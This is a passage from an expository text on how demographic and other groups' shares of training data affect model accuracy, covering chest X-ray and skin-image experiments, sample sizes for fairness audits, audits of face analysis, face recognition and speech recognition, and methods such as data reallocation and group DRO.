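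These shares are illustrations more than recommendations, since the fitted exponents differed between groups in every one of the five data sets.

### Women and men in chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained a network to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays, drawing on a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 images, 56.5% of them of men. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data, each containing 48,568 images. They gave the male and female sets equal numbers of images of each disease, so differences in how common the diseases were in men and women could not explain the results.

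Networks trained only on men had a lower AUC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. When a sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC was still significantly lower than with equal shares. Raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if learning curves flatten and the sexes have much in common. The pattern also appeared with two other network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert.

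Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of these differences, which later researchers have described as small. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on both collections with a stricter design. Patients in the NIH collection had up to 184 X-rays each, so a few people could dominate a training set. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, preferring images that showed the disease, and trained models on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women.

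The share of women in the training data affected accuracy for some diseases, sometimes strongly. For others, one sex had the higher AUC whatever the share. In the NIH data, networks recognised pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men even when all of the training images were of women. In CheXpert, they recognised it better in women. To test the idea that breast tissue obscures women's lungs, Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image. This reduced accuracy slightly for both sexes but did not close the gap.

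When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps for pneumothorax appeared only in tests on the NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on. This suggests that the cause lies in the NIH test images or their labels. Wrong labels may be one cause, since accuracy rose considerably when the researchers chose images labelled with a disease over random ones. Treatment could be another, because pneumothorax classifiers rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, and tend to miss patients who don't have one, as *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) shows. If drains were more common among the men with pneumothorax in a test set, a classifier would appear to work better on men regardless of how many women it had trained on.

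*Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues, 2022) found no clear effect of sex on the detection of COVID-19. Accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% across 11 ratios of men to women in the training data. This is weak evidence that each sex's share doesn't matter, because the main comparison combines accuracy for both sexes, which could hide a loss for one and a gain for the other. The COVID-19 images also came from a different source than the rest, so the network may have learned to tell the sources apart. Age had a more consistent effect. Networks trained on one age band were less accurate on patients whose ages were further from that band.

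A similar pattern appears outside classification. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* examines models that estimate how far a person's brain measurements are from normal. The models' errors tended to be lower for whichever sex was overrepresented in the training data, and the difference grew with the imbalance, up to a ratio of 10 to 1.

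### Groups that the model represents differently

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied why a group's share of the training data matters for some groups and not for others. To compare many ways of dividing the same data, they trained a base model on a random part of each data set, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on sets of fixed size in which a group's share went from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

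For each attribute, they fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy (100% minus its balanced error) against its share of the training data, then averaged the two groups' slopes. The table gives this average as the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, from a share of 0% to one of 100%, when fine-tuning could change the whole network.

| Data | Attribute that defines the groups | Change in balanced accuracy |
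|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | front or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | age | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | race | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays | random split | 0.0 |
| Skin images | source of the image | 12.9 |
| Skin images | location on the body | 8.2 |
| Skin images | sex | 5.8 |
| Skin images | age | 4.9 |
| Skin images | random split | −1.0 |
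| Online comments | mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| Online comments | mentions race | 3.7 |
| Online comments | mentions gender | 2.3 |
| Online comments | random split | 0.8 |

Results for the random splits varied by up to about 1 point, which gives a rough estimate of chance variation. Compared with that, changing the share of women or of non-white patients made no detectable difference in the X-ray data, but changing the shares of different views did. Sex mattered much more in the skin images than in the X-rays, so sensitivity to the same attribute can differ between datasets.

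Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why a larger share of the training data helps some groups more than others. A group that benefits more may have been scarce in the base model's training data, the base model may have been inaccurate on it, or its labels may have been unbalanced. None of these held consistently. The correlation between low initial accuracy and larger gains was 0.93 in the online comments but 0.06 in the skin images.

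Their own explanation is based on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a network computes from an input just before its last layer. If malignant lesions from two sources produce similar lists, a last layer that works for one source should work for the other. Otherwise, the network must be trained on examples from both.

They measured the difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The comparison is between members of the two groups with the same label. If this distance is at most ε for each label, and two classifiers differ only in their last layers, the theorem states that

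change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

The theorem holds because each classifier's balanced accuracy on the group differs from its overall balanced accuracy by at most ε. Switching classifiers can therefore change the group's balanced accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes the overall figure. If ε is 0.02 and overall balanced accuracy changes by 1 point, the group's can change by at most 5 points. The theorem guarantees that a group's share of the training data barely matters when the representations are similar, but it doesn't imply that share matters when they are different.

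The experiments suggest that accuracy on a group depends more on its share of the training data when the model's representations of the groups are further apart. In one test, models classified coloured handwritten digits as even or odd. The representations of low digits (below 5) and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share fell, but the share of red digits had little effect. In the X-rays, skin images and comments, accuracy also tended to change more steeply with a group's share for attributes with greater separation. The correlations between separation and steepness were between 0.33 and 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch.

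The measurements are less exact than the theorem. Alloula and colleagues calculated a separate distance for each number in the list and averaged them, and this average can be much smaller than the distance between the full lists. Small samples also exaggerate the distance, so even random splits of the skin images had distances above 0.25.

To test whether separation causes the effect of share on accuracy, the researchers penalised separation while training the X-ray base model. The distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average effect of share on accuracy fell from 1 percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty may have reduced the effect by making the model worse in general. Both distances are too large for the theorem to give a useful limit.

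### Why the scaling-law fits were unstable

Alloula and colleagues first tried to fit Rolf and colleagues' formula. For one sex in the X-ray data, the estimate of σ was 278 with a standard deviation of 647, and the estimate of τ was 3,002 with a standard deviation of 13,853. The estimates also changed substantially when they included a slightly different set of runs.

They attribute this mainly to groups whose accuracy doesn't depend on their share. If a group's own examples have no special effect, σ is close to zero, and any exponent p fits the data equally well. They point out that in the five data sets of *Representation Matters*, by contrast, every group improved at least somewhat as its share increased.

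A straight line is more stable because only its slope and starting point have to be estimated, but it hides the shape of the curve. On average, the slopes were about twice as steep between 0% and 10% and between 90% and 100% as over the whole range, so the first few examples from a missing group help more than you would expect from the table's averages.

### Balancing groups in surgical data

Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, asked whether group size explained the unequal accuracy of classifiers trained on a hospital's records. The classifiers predicted death within 30 days and acute kidney injury. The records covered 52,499 operations, including 39,838 on White patients and 10,207 on Black patients.

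The researchers randomly discarded records of White patients until both groups were the same size. The differences in error rates remained, and in several cases they grew. The classifiers missed a smaller share of Black patients with complications, but a larger share of White patients with complications. Training a separate classifier for each group reduced the disparities somewhat, which suggests that some patterns learned from one group did not suit the other.

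Unlike the experiments with a fixed total, this one cut the data from about 50,000 patients to 20,400. At the reported death rates, the smaller set would contain only about 280 deaths of Black patients and 350 of White patients. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of discarding data than about the effect of changing each group's share.

The data contained 26,206 women and 25,897 men, so unequal numbers of patients cannot explain why the classifiers missed a markedly higher proportion of kidney injuries in women. Kidney injury was less common among women (4.8%, against 7.8% of men), so the classifiers may have given women lower risk scores, and women may have crossed the threshold for a positive prediction less often. Leaving sex out of the data did not remove the gap in missed injuries.

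### When a group's share matters

A group's share of the training data matters most when the group is nearly absent and its examples differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the prediction. With the exponent fitted for animals in CIFAR-4, raising the group's share from 5% to 50% of the training images would cut its error by about two thirds, and going from 50% to 100% would cut the remaining error by about 28%. For women in the census data, the same tenfold increase would reduce the term that depends on their own records by only 4%, because the men's records also contained most of the information needed to make predictions about women.

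A model's earlier training also matters, and it may explain part of the disagreement about sex in chest X-rays. When Larrazabal and colleagues trained a network on an all-male set, it had no X-rays of women to learn from. Alloula and colleagues' base model had already trained on 33,237 X-rays of both sexes, so it had learned from X-rays of women even when their share of the fine-tuning data was 0%. When they trained networks from scratch, the effects of share were up to ten times as large as when they fine-tuned only the last layer. Smaller fine-tuning sets also made the X-ray model slightly more sensitive to share.

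Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two general-purpose X-ray models and found that including both views, or both types of scanner, in equal numbers raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Balancing by sex or race had little effect, though the models could still have been less accurate for some of these groups. Developers who adapt a large existing model may therefore need to pay more attention to imaging conditions than to patients' demographics when choosing the proportions of their fine-tuning data.

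## Accuracy gaps measured in deployed systems

Auditors of a commercial system can usually only submit test cases and count the mistakes. They can't retrain the system on a different mix of groups, the way researchers did with chest X-rays, and many vendors don't disclose their training data. With enough test cases, auditors can show that a system is less accurate for one group than for another. They need other evidence to show that a shortage of training examples is the cause, because poor photographs, wrong labels, a harder task or the choice of threshold can produce the same gap.

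### How many test cases an audit needs

If a system classifies a share a of n test cases from a group correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group is

a ± 1.96·√(a(1 − a)/n).

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is 0.588/√n, or about 8.3 percentage points with 50 test cases and 0.8 points with 5,000. The formula is crude with only 50 cases, and the Wilson interval, a better approximation, runs from 79% to 96%. If the system makes no mistakes, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, even though the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, or 6% with 50 cases.

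Comparing two groups takes more data, because both estimates are uncertain. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the number of cases that an audit needs to have a good chance of detecting a real gap. This chance is called the power of the test, and 80% is a common target. At the usual 5% significance level, 80% power requires the true gap to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard error of its estimate. If the accuracies are 90% and 85%, each group needs

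n = 2.80² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

test cases. A gap of 10 points (90% against 80%) takes only about 200 per group, while a gap of 1 point (90% against 89%) takes almost 15,000.

Auditors who draw test cases at random get few from a small group. If the less accurate group makes up 5% of the population, they need about 8,300 cases to detect the 5-point gap, of which about 415 come from that group. The small group needs fewer than 680 cases because the sample of everyone else is large enough to estimate their accuracy almost exactly.

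Some error rates are calculated from only part of the sample. For example, the share of sick patients that a system misses depends only on sick patients. If 5% of patients are sick, an audit of missed cases needs 20 times as many patients as the formula above gives.

Groups defined by several attributes at once soon become too small to test. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 combinations (2³ × 3 × 9 × 12) of three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A test set of 10,000 people would contain fewer than four per combination on average, and an average of 680 would take about 1.8 million people. Even if a system were equally accurate for everyone, testing all 2,592 groups at the 5% level would wrongly flag about 130 by chance.

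For very small groups, the result of an audit can depend entirely on whether the auditor presumes the system is fair or unfair. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy for every group, and one group has 20 test cases. Under the tests that Himmelreich and colleagues describe, an auditor who presumes the system is fair would pass it with 11 correct answers, while one who presumes it is unfair would require 17.

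An auditor could weight each group's gap by the group's share of the test data, so that the uncertain estimates for small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups and rewards leaving them out. If a system is 15% accurate on a group and 85% accurate overall, the gap is 70 points. The weighted gap is 14 points if the group makes up 20% of the test data but only 0.7 points if it makes up 1%.

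### Gender classification in 2017

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They thought the existing test sets were unsuitable because people with lighter skin made up 80% of one and 86% of another. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which Buolamwini and Gebru combined into "lighter" (I to III) and "darker" (IV to VI). These are the shares of each group that the programs misclassified in April and May 2017:

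| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value, but they only add up to the overall error if they are ordinary error rates.)

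The sample was large enough to detect gaps of this size. The 95% interval for IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women is about 29% to 40%, far above its error rate on any other group. Microsoft's perfect score on lighter-skinned men is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.8%.

Image quality could have caused part of the gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people with a wide range of skin types. The error on darker-skinned women was 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to the figures for the whole sample. None of the programs made a mistake on the roughly 27 lighter-skinned women. With so few women, the true error could be as high as 10%, still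 well below the error on darker-skinned women. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore can't explain most of the gap. Cameras could still have recorded less detail in darker faces, since default settings often suit lighter skin.

The choice of threshold probably explains more. Each program computes some kind of score and answers "female" on one side of a threshold set by the vendor. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but under 1% of darker-skinned men, so its threshold strongly favored "male" for these faces. If women's and men's scores follow normal curves of equal spread, the threshold for darker faces could be moved until both sexes had the same error rate. By this rough calculation, Face++ would then misclassify about 8% of darker-skinned people and IBM about 22%. The same adjustment for lighter faces gives about 2% for both programs. A badly placed threshold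 could account for much of Face++'s error on darker-skinned women, but for less of IBM's.

The vendors did not document their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in that data. This is plausible, and public test sets at the time contained mostly light-skinned faces, which shows how easily developers could collect such a sample. But nobody outside the companies could compare the number of training examples for each group with its error rate.

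The vendors have since updated these programs, so the figures describe older versions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests programs on a related task, estimating a person's age from a photograph. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, both average errors and demographic gaps were falling among the newest programs in NIST's May 2026 results.

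### Face recognition by region, sex and age

A face recognition program compares photographs rather than sorting faces into fixed classes. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists to get a similarity score, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. The consequences of an error depend on how the program is used. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, but a false match in a search for wanted people could lead to a false accusation.

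False positives are rare, so measuring their rate takes very large samples. NIST often sets a program's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000 pairs of photographs. Estimating such a rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 13 million independent pairs. Government photographs make this feasible. In one analysis, NIST compared pictures of 696,288 people in about 195 billion pairs. Chance variation in the sample is therefore a minor concern in NIST's main comparisons.

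*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. False positive rates were also higher for women than for men, and higher for the youngest and oldest people than for middle-aged adults. But some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable differences in false positives.

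Large differences remain in recent results. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the false match rates of one algorithm at a single threshold. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times as high.

#### What a factor of 100 means

Such ratios make the difference between groups' scores look larger than it is. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a normal curve and the threshold is about 4 standard deviations above the average, so that 0.003% of pairs exceed it. If another group's scores are one standard deviation higher, 0.13% of its pairs exceed the same threshold, about 43 times as many. If that group's scores for pairs of the same person are also higher by the same amount, the program distinguishes people equally well in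 both groups, and a separate threshold for each group would remove the gap.

Most systems use a single threshold because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that fix each group's false positive rate and compare only the false negatives. This amounts to giving each group its own threshold, which hides the differences that users of a real system would experience.

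#### When a group is common in the database

NIST's current test of database searches divides people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth. The database contains 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that the false positive rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match, is 0.2% for Eastern European women. NIST's examples include rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women (40%) and about 19 times as high for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate is more than 3 times the rate for Eastern European women.

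Part of these differences comes from the gallery. A larger number of similar people in it means more chances of a false match. If a program compares the new photograph with each stored one in turn, the false positive rate of a search is roughly

number of people from the same group in the gallery × false match rate per comparison.

The gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Adjusting for these group sizes lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. The software's ability to tell members of the same group apart therefore differs much less between these two groups than the search results suggest. A larger share of the gallery makes a group's false positives more common, unlike a larger share of the training data, which would normally make them rarer.

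This correction is approximate because it leaves out matches between groups, which are much less common. It also doesn't apply to programs that search in other ways, e.g. by adjusting each score to the rest of the gallery.

#### Training data or photographs?

NIST says false positive rates differ because developers don't train their algorithms on diverse data and don't train them to equalise the rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises the tests of one-to-one comparisons, says only that under-representation in the training data "can" have this effect. NIST tests the software as a black box, so it infers the cause from the results.

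The best evidence that unequal training data causes these gaps comes from differences between developers. In the 2019 tests, some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, reversing the usual pattern. This may be because developers in China presumably train on more East Asian faces. The reversal could also occur if developers trained on similar data but chose among designs by testing them on local faces. Poor photographs probably don't explain the differences, because they appear with well-lit, front-facing portraits.

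Photographs matter much more for false negatives. On US police mugshots, which follow a standard set-up designed to work for all races, Grother and colleagues found the lowest false negative rates among white and African American people. On lower-quality border photographs, the rates were generally highest among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The populations in the two data sets differ, but the algorithms had the same training in both tests, so a shortage of training examples alone can't explain the change. NIST points to underexposed photographs of dark skin, and to cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people, who then appear at an angle.

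Poor photographs can also cause false positives. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example in which two different people received a high similarity score when one image was only 32 by 24 pixels. If cameras tended to record one group from further away, that group could have more false matches even with balanced training data.

Some groups are also harder to recognise. Grother reports a test of a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm with a gallery balanced by sex and age group. When the search photograph was ten years newer than the stored one, the program missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph showed them as young teenagers. Recognition worked best for people aged 30 to 60. Teenagers' faces change quickly, so their photographs contain less information about how they will look ten years later. More training examples of teenagers might help, but they wouldn't restore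 that information.

Errors in the test labels matter most when the program itself makes few errors. Grother notes that government databases sometimes contain the same person under two identities. If this affects 1 in 10,000 of the pairs that NIST labels as different people, a perfect program would appear to have a false match rate of 0.0001, more than three times the 0.00003 that NIST often uses to set the threshold. If such duplicates were more common in one group, a program with the same false match rate for every group would appear to have a higher rate for that one.

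### Speech recognition for Black and white Americans

In a 2020 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition systems on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The recordings came from five US cities and lasted 19.8 hours. The researchers matched the two groups' speech samples by age and gender. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The average was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a large gap.

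The average error rate understates how much more often transcripts are useless for Black speakers than for white speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that at least half the words were wrong in over 20% of samples from Black speakers, compared with under 2% of samples from white speakers. The samples averaged 15 seconds.

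There were more than 2,000 samples, but error rates tend to be similar across samples from the same speaker, so the number of speakers limits the precision of the estimated gap. If word error rates varied between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in each group, the 95% interval for the gap would extend about 6 points either side of the estimate. A gap of 16 points would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

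According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*, the Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language and the white speakers' from Voices of California. Differences in microphones, background noise or interview style could therefore have contributed to the gap.

Koenecke and colleagues investigated the cause of the gap by comparing identical phrases spoken by Black and white people. A speech recogniser typically combines an acoustic model, which links sounds to possible words, with a language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is. If the systems had failed mainly because of unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar, the gap should have shrunk when both groups said the same words. It was just as large, so the researchers attributed it to the acoustic models. The comparison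 doesn't rule out differences in recording conditions, which would also affect identical phrases.

Koenecke's *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* also reports that word error rates were higher when speakers used more features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own pronunciation and grammar. If this pattern holds among speakers from the same collection, recording differences between the two collections can't explain it.

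The companies' training data were not public, but Koenecke speculated that the companies relied heavily on English spoken by white Americans, and recommended that they collect more speech from speakers of African American Vernacular English and other non-standard varieties. The evidence for this explanation is stronger than it is for gender classification, because the researchers located the problem in the part of the system that learns from recorded speech. They still couldn't tell how many hours of speech from these speakers each company had used, or how quickly errors would fall with more. The results describe the systems the companies offered at the time, not current ones.

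### Skin lesions and skin tone

An audit of a medical system may need information that nobody recorded. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the example of a neural network that detected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as accurately as experts. They pointed out that nobody could measure how accurate such systems are for people with different skin types without a data set that records skin colour and other characteristics.

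Even a large test set with labels for skin type may contain very few malignant lesions on dark skin. Suppose a test set has 10,000 lesions, 5% of them are from patients with dark skin, and 5% of the lesions in each group are malignant. It would contain only 25 malignant lesions on dark skin. If a classifier detects 90% of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. To distinguish a detection rate of 90% in one group from 85% in another, an audit would need about 680 malignant lesions from each group, or 13,600 lesions per group if 5% are malignant.

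Wrong diagnoses in the test data could produce a false accuracy gap. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of lesions in both groups, but the recorded diagnosis is wrong for 2% of lesions on light skin and 10% of lesions on dark skin. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the classifier agrees with the record in 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2% of cases on light skin and 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86.0% on dark skin. The audit would show a gap of about 7 points, and a larger test set would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

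Even with unlimited training data, a classifier can also miss a larger share of cancers in one group because cancer is less common there. Suppose 20% of lesions are malignant in one group and 5% in the other, and the features are equally informative in both. In the earlier model of two normally distributed classes with a signal strength of 1.75, a classifier that knows the group and minimises zero-one error misses about 9% of cancers in the first group and 18% in the second. Changing the second group's threshold could equalise the two rates, but it would cause more false alarms in that group.

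The source of the images is another possible cause. It mattered more than the patient's sex or age in Alloula and colleagues' experiments on skin images. If most photographs of dark skin came from one or two clinics, an audit by skin tone would partly measure how well the classifier handles those clinics' cameras, lighting and choice of patients. To separate the effect of skin tone from that of the clinic, auditors would need photographs of both light and dark skin from the same clinics, much as the South African portraits allowed faces to be compared under similar conditions.

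## Trials of ways to narrow the gap

### The second audit of face-analysis programs

Within seven months of the *Gender Shades* audit, all three vendors had released new versions of their programs. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these versions on the same portraits and found that error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points overall and by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program had misclassified 20.8% of these women in 2017, so its new error rate was at most about 3%. The largest fall must have been at Face++ or IBM, which both started near 35%, and it left an error rate of about 4%. Darker-skinned women, who had been the worst-off group, made up 21% of the test set, so that fall alone would have lowered overall error by about 6.5 points, which is most of that program's improvement.

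The second audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out. Amazon's program had an overall error of 8.7% and misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Kairos's had an overall error of 6.6% and misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. These results suggest that public criticism prompted the three original vendors to act, although nobody had tested earlier versions of Amazon's and Kairos's programs on these portraits.

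The audit can't show how much of the improvement came from additional training data. The vendors could also have changed their networks or thresholds, or tuned their programs to portraits like those the programs had misclassified. By the rough calculation given earlier, a better threshold alone would have left Face++ misclassifying about 8% of darker-skinned people and IBM about 22%. An error rate of 4% on darker-skinned women suggests that at least one vendor did more than change its threshold, unless its error rate on darker-skinned men rose.

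Collecting more data from a small group also burdens its members. If a group makes up 5% of the population and a developer wants it to supply half of the training set, each member is 19 times as likely as someone outside the group to have their face or medical record collected. Some will object, especially if the product could help the police identify them. Developers can respect that by asking for consent, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Differential privacy would limit what the model reveals about them, but in the experiments with handwritten digits it reduced accuracy the most for the scarce class.

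### Choosing which examples to add

A developer with a limited budget could collect examples until all groups are equal in size. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a faster method. Their model has two labels and two backgrounds, which makes four groups, as in the waterbird photographs. One set of normally distributed features reflects the label and another reflects the background, and m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly each set separates its two values.

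The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training mix gives the background features a relative weight τ and has an intercept b. With y and a standing for the label and the background, each +1 or −1, its accuracy on a group is

Φ( (m₁ + y·a·τ·m₂ + y·b) / √(m₁ + τ²·m₂) ).

If all groups are equally large, τ and b are zero and every group has an accuracy of Φ(√m₁), which is 92.1% for m₁ = 2. If label and background usually match in the training data, τ is positive, which lowers accuracy on the groups where they don't match. Pan and colleagues calculate how a small change in the mix of groups would affect τ and b, and through them the average of the four groups' accuracies. They then change the mix in the direction that raises this average fastest, and repeat. To estimate m₁ and m₂, the developer trains one model and measures its accuracy on each group.

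The researchers tested the method on images of birds, cars and celebrities and on online comments, with three unbalanced starting mixes for each. They changed the training set in steps, either in the direction the method calculated or straight towards equal group sizes. After 15 steps, following the calculated direction gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 cases, by 1.4 to 12.2 percentage points. The largest difference was on celebrity photographs, with 64.0% compared with 51.8%. With three training runs each, 7 of the 12 cases showed a statistically significant difference in average accuracy across groups.

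These figures are probably optimistic, because Pan and colleagues picked starting mixes for which their theory predicted a substantial advantage. The theory assumes unlimited data and a test set with equal groups, so no training mix can beat equal groups in the end, but many come close. A tenth of the mixes they sampled had an average accuracy above 91.8%, compared with 92.1% for equal groups.

A developer who doesn't insist on exact equality can keep more data when one group is tiny. In one set of 9,000 bird images, the smallest group had 28. Subsampling to equal groups leaves 112 images, while the calculated mix leaves 454 and had a worst-group accuracy of 84.8%. (For equal groups, the paper gives 83.7% for the worst group and 77.7% for the average. The worst group can't be above the average, so these two figures are probably swapped.)

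### When the new data come from another source

In those experiments, the added examples came from the same collection as the original ones. A hospital that has used all its own records usually has to add records from other hospitals, whose patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studied this with 12 US hospitals and models that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

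To choose among sources, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily it did so, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other, although the correlation was only −0.30. At a hospital labelled 199, the AUC was 0.842 with its own data. It rose to 0.855 with data from the three most similar hospitals and fell to 0.826 with data from the three least similar.

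Adding data from similar hospitals did not reliably help the worst-off group. Data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at one hospital, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples are the cause. Hospital 199's patients were 96% white, so a test set of 400 would contain only about seven Black patients, and one changed prediction would move the accuracy for Black patients by about 14 points.

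*When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding an external data set lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of cases, even when the evaluation included data from that same source. It attributes the harm to misleading correlations that arise from combining sources. For example, if one hospital has much sicker patients, a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, returned to the 12 hospitals to look at ethnic groups separately. They trained on 1,000 patients from the target hospital, then added 1,000 from a single source. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the source that helped each group most, the median source and the worst one:

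| Patients | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |

Some of this spread must be due to chance, because the researchers identified the best and worst sources from the measured accuracies, and the smaller groups had few test patients. The median gains are a better guide to what a developer can expect when picking a source without knowing how well it works.

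Neither increasing a group's share of the data nor adding more of its patients reliably raised its accuracy. The similarity score didn't predict the changes in accuracy within groups. The difference between a group's predicted and actual death rates was a better predictor. Each wrong prediction changes the predicted number of deaths by one, so this difference can't exceed the error rate. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues recommend choosing the data source that reduces this difference most, which requires knowing the outcomes of some of the group's patients at the target hospital.

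They also tried recalibrating the models' probabilities on 200 further patients. They write in their summary that combining this with data from other hospitals improves both the best and the worst outcomes. Their figures support this for white patients, whose worst result improved from −3.4 to +1.2 points, but not for patients in the "other" category, whose worst result fell from −3.4 to −13.0.

### Training for the worst-off group

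Developers who can't collect more data can change what the training algorithm minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with

max over groups g of (average training loss in group g).

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight. At each step, it samples a group, multiplies that group's weight by e^(η·loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the sampled group's weight. Groups with high losses thus gain influence until their losses fall. Each training example must be labelled with its group, but new cases need no label.

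This method can fail when a large network fits every training example, because every group's training loss is then near zero and giving some groups more weight has almost no effect. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the network's weights or stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new data for the bird and celebrity photographs and for MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction.

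| Data | Ordinary training, standard settings | Group DRO, standard settings | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
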